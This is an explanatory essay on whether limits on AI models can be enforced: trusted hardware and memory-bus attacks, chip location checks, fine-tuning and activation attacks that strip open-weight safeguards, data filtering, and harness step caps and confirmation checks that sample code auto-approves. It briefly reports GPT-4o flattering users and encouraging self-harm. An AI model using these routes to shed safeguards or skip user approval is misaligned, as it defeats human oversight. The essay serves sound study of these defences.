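A trusted execution environment, a form of trusted hardware, is a protected region of a processor that encrypts its data in memory and keeps out other software, including the operating system. Its most useful feature here is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running so that a remote party can check it.

Suppose an AI company wants a bank to run its model in the bank's own machine room without giving the bank the weights. At the factory, the chip's maker seals a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. The company sends the bank the encrypted weights and an approved program for running them. The chip loads the program into its protected region and computes a measurement, a short number that changes if anyone alters any part of the program. It signs this measurement together with a random number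 that the company has just sent, so the bank can't replay an old answer. The company checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved. It releases the key to the weights only if both checks pass, and encrypts that key so that only the protected program can read it.

Attestation lets a server check which program composed a message, which the web shop could not do. If the bank's engineers delete a step cap from the approved program, the measurement changes and the program doesn't receive the key. A trick like the Denuvo hypervisor's also fails, because software can't produce the signature without the sealed key. The scheme therefore works only while that key stays secret and nobody can read or alter the protected memory.

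### Breaking into server chips for under $1,000

A processor has little storage of its own, so protected programs keep most of their data, encrypted, in ordinary memory modules. Anyone who opens the case can watch the traffic between the processor and those modules. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) did this and showed that the addresses, which were not encrypted, revealed which parts of memory a program was using. But the equipment reportedly cost around $170,000, and companies that relied on trusted hardware could dismiss such attacks as laboratory work.

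Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 took away that reassurance. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads protected data and extracts an Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Tampers with protected memory on Intel and AMD chips |
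| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from protected AMD machines |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that second-hand electronics were enough to carry out WireTap. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM, said an attacker needed only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a machine's owner already has that. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

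In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited the deterministic memory encryption in Intel's server chips, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer can't read the values but can see when one repeats. Intel adopted this method to protect up to a terabyte of memory, because the stronger encryption in its earlier PC chips could protect only 512 megabytes.

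That was enough to steal a signing key. To sign a statement, the chip multiplies by a secret number a few bits at a time, looking up an entry for each group of bits in a table it has just computed. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the chip filled the table in a predictable order. When the chip later fetched an entry, they matched the encrypted value to their record, which gave them those bits of the secret number. Observing one signing operation gave them enough to work out the key. Their equipment could watch only one of the server's memory channels, so they altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

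With the stolen key, they could sign a false statement about any program on any computer, and it would pass as one from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine. They also presented an attestation from someone else's Nvidia graphics processor as their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running AI software without protection. In the bank's case, the AI company would see a valid signature and the right measurement, and send an unprotected machine the key to its weights.

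The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. According to Red Hot Cyber, Intel and AMD had given the same answer to an earlier interposer attack, and Arm had said that its guarantees did not cover physical access either. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

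These replies are consistent with the chips' intended use. The vendors designed them for data centres, to protect a customer from other customers and from intruders in the cloud company's software, and they relied on the cloud company to guard the building. Anderson also assumed a guarded building in 1972. Problems arose when projects used the chips to avoid trusting whoever held them. Some blockchain networks, for example, admit any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several began to check that a machine is in a known secure data centre. These networks must therefore trust an operator again, which they had hoped to avoid.

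### Why some game consoles held out

Trusted hardware has done better in game consoles, even though owners have physical access to the machine for years. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and for more than a decade nobody published a practical way to play pirated games on it. The protections on Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted about four years, until hackers found that Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature, which let them calculate its private signing key.

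Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker from the start. It controlled the whole machine, kept the important keys inside the main processor and allowed only signed code to run. New games could require updated system software. The company could also ban a modified console from its online service, which for many players was a major reason to own one.

Xbox One owners also had relatively little reason to try to break the console's security. Many of its games also came out on Windows, where they were easier to pirate, and from 2016 hobbyists could run their own programs in an official developer mode. The PlayStation 3 suggests that having less reason to attack a console matters. Sony originally let owners install Linux on it but withdrew the feature in 2010. The group that broke the console within the year argued that its earlier security had depended on giving skilled people little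 reason to attack it.

Phones are a harder test because many capable people want to break them. In a discussion of the online proposal *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, one commenter observed that nobody had published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running recent software. This is real evidence that Apple's engineering is effective, although someone who finds a jailbreak may earn far more by selling it privately than by publishing it.

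A console maker can also tolerate an attack that each owner has to repeat with a soldering iron, but a model's weights stop being secret after a single leak.

### Models that run only with permission

The security of encrypted weights therefore depends heavily on who has the server. A bank with a contract has physical access but little to gain from theft and much to lose. A dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service might consider the theft worthwhile, and an interposer costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model. If the company sold the same locked server to the public, it would have to assume that some buyers wanted only the weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

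*OML* (Cheng, 2025) surveys ways to let anyone download a model and run it on their own computer, but only with the owner's permission for each use. The idea began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI and cryptocurrency. In the simplest design, the program checks for the owner's signature before it runs the model. A user can delete this check, as the kettle customer deleted the script.

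An improved version builds the check into the model's arithmetic. Many neural networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the signature is missing, the program replaces every number below one with one, which makes the model's answers useless. To restore them, a user has to find and repair the altered steps, but these are all on his disk. Cheng concedes that this method only makes reverse engineering harder.

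Fully homomorphic encryption offers much stronger protection. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the user could run the model with encrypted weights and get an encrypted answer that only the model's owner could decrypt. The limit would hold because the user would need the owner to decrypt each answer. But Cheng puts the slowdown at about a thousandfold, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours. The model must also work in whole numbers, which may make it less accurate.

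Trusted hardware would be faster. Unmitigated Risk dates Nvidia's first graphics processor with this feature, the H100, to 2023, so Cheng's objection that graphics processors lacked it is out of date. But a home user has the time and privacy to attach an interposer, for reasons that may range from saving money to removing a safeguard. Cheng also points out that no protection on the model prevents a user from collecting enough authorised answers to train a copy, so the owner can only ration those answers.

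The most practical version detects unauthorized use instead of preventing it. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to secret questions, then puts those questions to services that might be using it without paying. Researchers embedded 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model without measurable harm to its performance. Fingerprints can expose a business that sells access to a stolen model, but not someone who runs the model in private. Cheng also acknowledges that catching a user afterwards is little help if a single harmful answer has already done the damage.

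### Safety rules inside AI chips

A few companies design nearly all the powerful chips needed to run large models. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes to use this bottleneck by building graphics processors that would not load a model without a certificate from a safety authority, much as a browser warns about a website without one. Nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe, so the authority might certify only that the weights are the ones the developer released. This would block versions with the safeguards removed, but also harmless modifications, so the proposal would apply the rule only to the most capable models.

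The chip would first have to recognise such a model. A language model reaches the processor as long lists of numbers to multiply, and so do weather forecasts and many other programs. A user could split up the model or disguise it as something else, much as miners disguised their work from Nvidia's limiter. If the chip refused all uncertified work, it would be useless to most of its buyers.

The proposal would put the check in Nvidia's driver, which runs on the owner's computer. A commenter recommended building it into the chip, and the proposal's author has made a prototype on AMD's trusted hardware, the same family that TEE.fail attacked. The rule is meant to stop people, including criminals and governments, who would own the chips or rent them from a willing supplier. Older chips without the check would keep working. The rule might still stop casual users from running a model with its safeguards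 removed, if Nvidia had a reason to make its product less attractive.

### Chips that report where they are

Lawmakers in Washington have focused on the narrower question of whether chips have ended up in China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would require exported AI chips to verify their location within 180 days. The government would also study tamper prevention and "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing), and could later make them compulsory.

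The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose among methods such as location signals and periodic inspections, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, rightly objects that smugglers can prepare for inspections they can predict.

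Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, but was close to doing so. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking rules potentially infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), a sponsor of the bill said that Nvidia's own staff had told him they could implement the tracking.

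On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from communication delays.

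Delay is useful for checking a chip's location because the owner can lengthen it but can't shorten it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The reply also needs a signature from a sealed key to show that it came from the right chip. If smugglers extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

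Smugglers and their customers have physical access to the chips and strong reasons to try to defeat the chips' protections. A leading AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a Chinese buyer may have the resources of a large company or a state. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips.

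A location check nevertheless has to do less than a lock, because it doesn't have to stop the chip from working. If a chip doesn't respond or responds too slowly, Nvidia can send an inspector or refuse the buyer's next order, and the buyer can't override that decision by altering the chips he already has. The risk of losing future orders gives a cloud company that needs new chips every year a strong reason to cooperate, but it does little to deter a front company that plans to take one shipment and disappear.

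A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check. The Commerce Department had responded in November with rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to those three countries, as well as to Indonesia and Brazil.

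## Agency limits trained into downloadable weights

Companies that publish open-weight models release the weights as an ordinary file that anyone can download, and the file contains both the model's abilities and any limits the developer trained into it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, and the Beijing company Moonshot does it with its Kimi models. Companies release weights this way because the methods that might let them publish a model and still control its use, sealing it inside a chip or encrypting it without much extra computation, aren't ready for models that strangers run at home.

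### How a model learns to stop and ask

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to shape what it does with that knowledge.

To teach a model to refuse, the developer collects harmful requests and pairs each one with a reply that declines and a reply that complies. Training adjusts the weights to make declining more likely and complying less likely. The same method can teach a limit on agency. For example, an agent has put a kettle in a basket and reached the payment page. In the preferred continuation, the agent asks its user to confirm, and in the other it pays. After enough examples, the model will usually ask before paying, even in shops that never appeared in its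 training.

This limit consists of small shifts in billions of numbers, whereas the script in the kettle shop's page is a piece of code that someone can find and delete. The shifts may be hard to find, as obfuscated code is meant to be, but a person who holds the file can remove the limit without finding them, by training the model further towards the behaviour that the developer trained it to avoid.

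Someone who downloads the weights also needs to do much less training than the developer did, because the model's abilities are still there. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over its abilities. A little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

Anyone who holds the weights can do this training, so publishing them turns the trained limit into a client-side check.

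### A file that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

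DJI could send its drones an update, even if some owners declined it, but the developer of an open-weight model has no way to send one to downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fix reaches users only if the people who built products on the model choose to adopt it.

As with a film's copy protection, only one person has to remove a model's limits, and everyone else can then download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

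The size of the best models offers some protection. Tse and colleagues argue that fine-tuning or even running the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the company's latest model in the class of 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up about 3 terabytes. But a group with the right equipment could modify the model and sell access to customers who need only an internet connection.

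A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, so caution helps most before then. The developer can first offer the model through an API, watch how people use it, and strengthen the safeguards or cancel the weights release if it sees something alarming. Moonshot planned little time for this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its API in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November.

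A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server, so that nobody could run the model without the server. Casper and colleagues call this split deployment and list two obstacles. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with large models. The two parts must also exchange data for every word the model produces, which slows the model down.

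### From a few examples to a systematic test

Studies from 2023 and 2024, cited in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to degrade a model's safety training. Other researchers then proposed dozens of defences, but each team tested its own in its own way, so it was hard to tell which worked.

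In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a common test on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five to which other researchers had added defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Most of the attacks retrained the model on harmful examples, in English or other languages. Two retrained it on harmless material, and one left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would.

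They then gave the model harmful requests and scored its replies from 0 to 1. To score highly, a reply had to be compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results could mislead. After the most aggressive retraining, one Qwen model complied with everything, but its test score had fallen from 59 per cent to 18 per cent, and it would have given a criminal little useful help.

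All 21 models failed, with at least one attack pushing each model's score above 0.74 while leaving its general ability largely intact. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't help either. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues retrained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 harmful examples, and it scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a related 8-billion-parameter model.

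The Llama results also show how little of the original safety training survived tampering. The test included earlier versions of the same models, from before the developer trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After tampering, the fully trained versions typically scored slightly higher than the earlier ones. They refused about as rarely and wrote better answers.

Retraining on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. This matters for honest users, whom client-side checks normally serve well. A company that downloads a model will often fine-tune it on its own invoices or customer letters to improve it at a particular job. This may make the model less likely to request approval before making a payment, even though the company wanted to keep that safeguard, and the company won't notice the change unless it tests for it.

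### Training a model to withstand retraining

Two of the best-known defences try to prevent later training from removing a model's refusals. In one of them, called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, measures how badly the resulting model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse after such an attack.

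The other, SEAM, tries to make an attack ruin the model. Fine-tuning works by computing a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and then stepping the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

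−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and benign tasks point in opposing directions, so each step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at everything else. An attacker who persists should end up with a compliant but incompetent model.

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that require no training. The first removes from the weights a single pattern in the model's internal activity that earlier research had found largely controls whether it refuses. In the second, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue from there. The researchers tried both on versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and counted how many of a standard set of harmful requests the model fulfilled.

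| Version of the model | No attack | Reply begun by the attacker | Refusal pattern removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The researchers tried 96 variants of the change, and the last column counts a request as fulfilled if any variant worked, which is the most favourable count for the attacker. Ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85 per cent of the full success rate. On two other sets of requests, SEAM's figure rose above 90 per cent, and the figures given for TAR range from 33 to 77 per cent.

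Kuo and colleagues explain the result by noting that the model acquired its harmful knowledge in pretraining. SEAM and TAR block one way of removing the refusal but do not delete that knowledge. When the researchers added the new attack to the rehearsals, its success rate fell by 10 to 20 per cent. This was an improvement, but like each fix to Nvidia's mining limiter, it dealt with a method that people had already found.

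TAR also looked somewhat better than its rivals in TamperBench. The published TAR model reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its score on the general exam fell from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent, mostly because of wrong answers and partly because of answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, none withstood the full set of attacks. Four of the seven left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended result on both models that had been trained to follow instructions.

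The defences did better when the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training examples harmful. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster, one Qwen model's score under this weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples by accident. It would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguard, because they can choose their own data and run more steps.

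Designers of defences have often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. At present it isn't very burdensome, since they estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

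### Forbidden and absent abilities

All these defences restrict an ability that the model still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring it. If a model has learned how to grow a dangerous virus and has also been trained not to explain it, an attacker only has to undo the training not to explain. If the model never learned how to grow the virus, the attacker has to teach it, which requires having the knowledge himself or at least a good collection of texts.

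O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. To find this material, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier trained on experts' labels to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

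The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public exam on subjects that experts consider close to biological weapons but harmless to publish. They first had to fix the exam, because a model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of four answers. On a version that prevented such tricks, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they performed as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects.

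O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted learning it, which the researchers judged a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

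Ten thousand steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, and anybody who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. They used a public collection of risky texts and exam questions that had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous instructions should be harder to gather than these stand-ins. Nobody yet knows how much of such material an attacker would need.

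A user can get around filtering more simply by giving the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the text, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summary.

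How much this weakness matters depends on what an attacker can find. He could read an answer on a public web page without a model's help. But experts usually search better than novices, and a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search less well. Casper and colleagues note that nobody appears to have tested this with large models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot has since tried filtering on one of the strongest open-weight models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's models got better at breaking into software with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where software rewards the model for completing tasks. For the public release, it removed the security material from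 both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without this filtering, which makes the filtering's effect visible. It tested both versions in-house on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack that could run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

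The unfiltered version gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The predecessor was already capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had found Kimi K3 better at developing such attacks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field in June.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not claim to have made the model safe, but by its more modest standard the filtering achieved something. Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the unfiltered Kimi would have been ahead of it and the released version was behind.

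Filtering probably did so much less here than in the biology experiment because it came later. O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before their models had learned anything. Moonshot started from the base of Kimi K3, as Maier notes, and filtered only the later training data, so the new model kept whatever security knowledge its predecessor had learned in pretraining.

The other difference is the skill involved. An exam question about a virus tests recall of a particular fact. To exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, form a guess, run a test, interpret the result and try again, and a good programmer does the same things to repair the flaw. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the earlier Kimi's reliability in long attacks to its ability to track its progress, interpret tool output correctly and recover when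 an approach failed. A developer that removed those abilities would no longer have a useful programming agent.

Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one form of filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is another reason not to expect too much from filtering. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. They also say it is still unclear whether filtering can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones in some areas, including hacking.

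### Whether a developer can leave agency out

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with propensities, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to provoke than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

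A model's habit of asking before paying is also a propensity. Paying without asking takes no special knowledge, so a developer can't prevent it by removing documents from the training data. The developer can only train the model to prefer asking, and anyone who holds the weights can train that preference away.

A more ambitious developer might try to publish a model that cannot act on its own for long. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes agentic intelligence as the ability to perceive, plan, reason and act in complex and changing surroundings. No list of forbidden terms would pick out the documents that teach these skills. Recipes and travel itineraries are plans, and a programmer's account of tracking down a bug teaches persistence and the use of tools. If a filter removed all such texts, the model would be bad at most of what people want from it.

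The developer could instead leave out the later training, in which a model practises long tasks with real tools. This would make the published model a noticeably worse agent, but the gap would be much easier to fill than the one in the biology experiment. An attacker has to find rare and sensitive texts to teach a model about dangerous viruses, but somebody teaching it to book flights or repair software can use harmless examples and produce more by recording an existing agent at work. Many companies would do this for ordinary business reasons.

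An agent's independence also comes partly from the harness, the software outside the weights that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action. According to Maier, Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly inside Claude Code, a harness made by its American competitor Anthropic. If a developer trained a model to stop after ten actions and report to a person, the user's harness could prompt it to continue, much as a script could type "yes" for an obfuscated agent.

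The harness also makes ignorance a weaker safeguard in an agent than in a model that only answers questions. In the open-book test, the researchers had to put the missing text into the prompt. An agent with a search tool can find the text and add it without its user's help. Ignorance may still slow the agent down, especially where the information is secret or takes an expert to recognise, but it no longer reliably limits the agent to what the model learned in training.

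To test tampering, Hossain, Kuo and their colleagues graded written replies to harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. Neither group measured whether an agent trained to ask before paying would still ask after someone had retrained it. Retraining would probably remove that limit at least as easily as it removes a refusal, since developers use the same kind of training to create both. It is less certain how well the altered agent would work. A model that keeps nine-tenths of its exam score might still make more mistakes over a task of several hundred steps, where a single early error can spoil everything that follows.

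Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune a copy for the worst uses it can think of, measure what that copy can do, and decide whether to publish based on the result. To test a limit on agency, the developer would also have to run the copy in the best harness available, because users will. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before the release.

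## Agency limits in software that the developer or user runs

Developers who build agents on a provider's model usually have no copy of its weights, so they can't train away its limits. But they normally write and run the harness, which contains many of the agency limits. They can change these limits as easily as an online shopper can change a price stored in her browser.

### One turn of the loop

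OpenAI publishes a guide for developers who want a model to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It includes a short example script that handles the whole exchange between the model and a desktop. Suppose a developer uses this script to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra buy a kettle from a web shop.

The script sends OpenAI's server the task and a description of one tool, which runs Python code on the desktop. The model replies with a call containing the tool's name and some code, perhaps to open the shop's page and take a screenshot. Nothing happens on the desktop until the script extracts the code and passes it to a function that runs it. The script then sends the screenshot to OpenAI, with an identifier that lets the server continue the same conversation. The model's next call might scroll down to the kettle and click on it. The loop continues until the model replies with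 a final message instead of a call.

The server stores the conversation, but the desktop, with its browser session and logins, exists only in the developer's environment, so OpenAI warns that continuing a conversation does not restore a session or a login. The developer also has to supply the function that runs the code, and OpenAI relies on that function to enforce execution limits and apply the developer's permission rules. According to the guide, when developers use OpenAI's ready-made software for the loop, the application owns "the session, permissions, and cleanup".

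OpenAI's competitors divide the work the same way. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 tools for actions such as taking a screenshot or clicking the left mouse button, and the developer's application runs every call in an environment the developer controls. OpenAI also offers a browser that it hosts, but developers have to choose it.

### Limits as lines in a script

OpenAI's script counts the model's responses in an ordinary loop. If the model has not finished by the twentieth response, the script reports an error and halts. A developer who wants 2,000 responses can change the limit in the script. OpenAI's server does not enforce the limit, and the script never sends the limit to the server.

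Other examples set different limits. The example in an earlier version of Google's guide, from May 2026, stops after 5 turns, and the one in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* stops after 10. One program in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* stops after 50. Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents, explains that a cap prevents a stuck model from running forever and limits what a failed task can cost.

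A cap limits only what the harness counts. A cap of 20 responses can allow far more than 20 actions, because the model writes code, and one script can click a button a thousand times. OpenAI recommends having the model write code for GPT-6 Astra, though it still supports an alternative in which the model lists each click and keystroke separately. To limit clicks, a developer would have to count them on the desktop, where they happen.

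The developer also controls the list of tools. With each request, her script sends the server this list, which describes the tools the model can call. The script halts if a call names any tool other than the one it has code to run. Only this check can prevent an action, since a model may call a tool that isn't on the list. The developer can add a tool by describing it in the request and writing the code to run it.

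Approval checks work in much the same way. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model must open a parcel's details on a web page and report the locker number. Before each action, the harness calls a function that permits only screenshots and left clicks on one control. The harness repeats the check at the moment of the click, because the page may have changed since the approval. This avoids relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

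As a restraint on the model, this function is close to Anderson's reference monitor. It is a few lines long, every action passes through it, and the model cannot alter it as long as the harness runs outside the environment the model controls. It does not restrain the developer, who can replace it with one that allows every action.

Many developers also state limits in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the harness sends with the task. Google provides a sample prompt that tells the model to stop and ask before it completes a purchase, sends a message, accepts legal terms or logs in to an account. The model will often follow such instructions, but the developer can delete any of them, and Google's server will then receive an ordinary request.

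OpenAI advises developers to apply limits in the application and its environment as well as in the model's instructions. This is good advice for someone who wants the limits to hold, because a check in the harness still works when the model ignores its instructions.

### A confirmation requested by the server

Google adds a safety system, run on its own servers, that classifies each action the model proposes as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Its categories of action include payments, messages, new accounts and legal agreements.

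If the kettle agent reaches the payment page and proposes to click the "Pay" button, the exchange goes as follows:

1. Google's server returns the position of the click, with a decision that the action requires confirmation and a short explanation.
2. The client, meaning the developer's harness, is supposed to show the explanation to the user and wait for an answer.
3. If the user agrees, the client clicks the button and takes a new screenshot.
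4. The client sends the server the screenshot, the address of the page and a field called "safety_acknowledgement", set to true.
5. The server accepts the result and the model proposes its next action.

By the end of the first step, the client has everything it needs to make the purchase. The server has marked the action as risky but still sends it to the client, so enforcement happens in the developer's code. Even when the safety system blocks an action, the client must halt or handle the interruption, according to Google's guide.

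Google's sample code for the second step is a function described in its comment as prompting the user for confirmation. The function prints the explanation on the screen and immediately returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. This is evidently a placeholder, since a note beside it gives "TERMINATE" as the alternative, and Google tells developers on the same page to ask the user. But a developer who copies the function unchanged will have an agent that acknowledges every warning without asking the user.

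The sample in the May version of the guide waited for the user to type yes or no, and Google Cloud's sample does the same. If the user types yes, both samples send the server the same field with the same value as the function that never prompts the user.

OpenAI's computer tool has a similar mechanism. When an action looks sensitive, OpenAI's server attaches a safety check to it, and the client has to return the check's details before the model will continue. Steel's starter programs return them automatically, without asking a person. Steel says this suits a demonstration but warns that a real product should ask a person about each check. To do that, the developer has to change a setting or rewrite the code.

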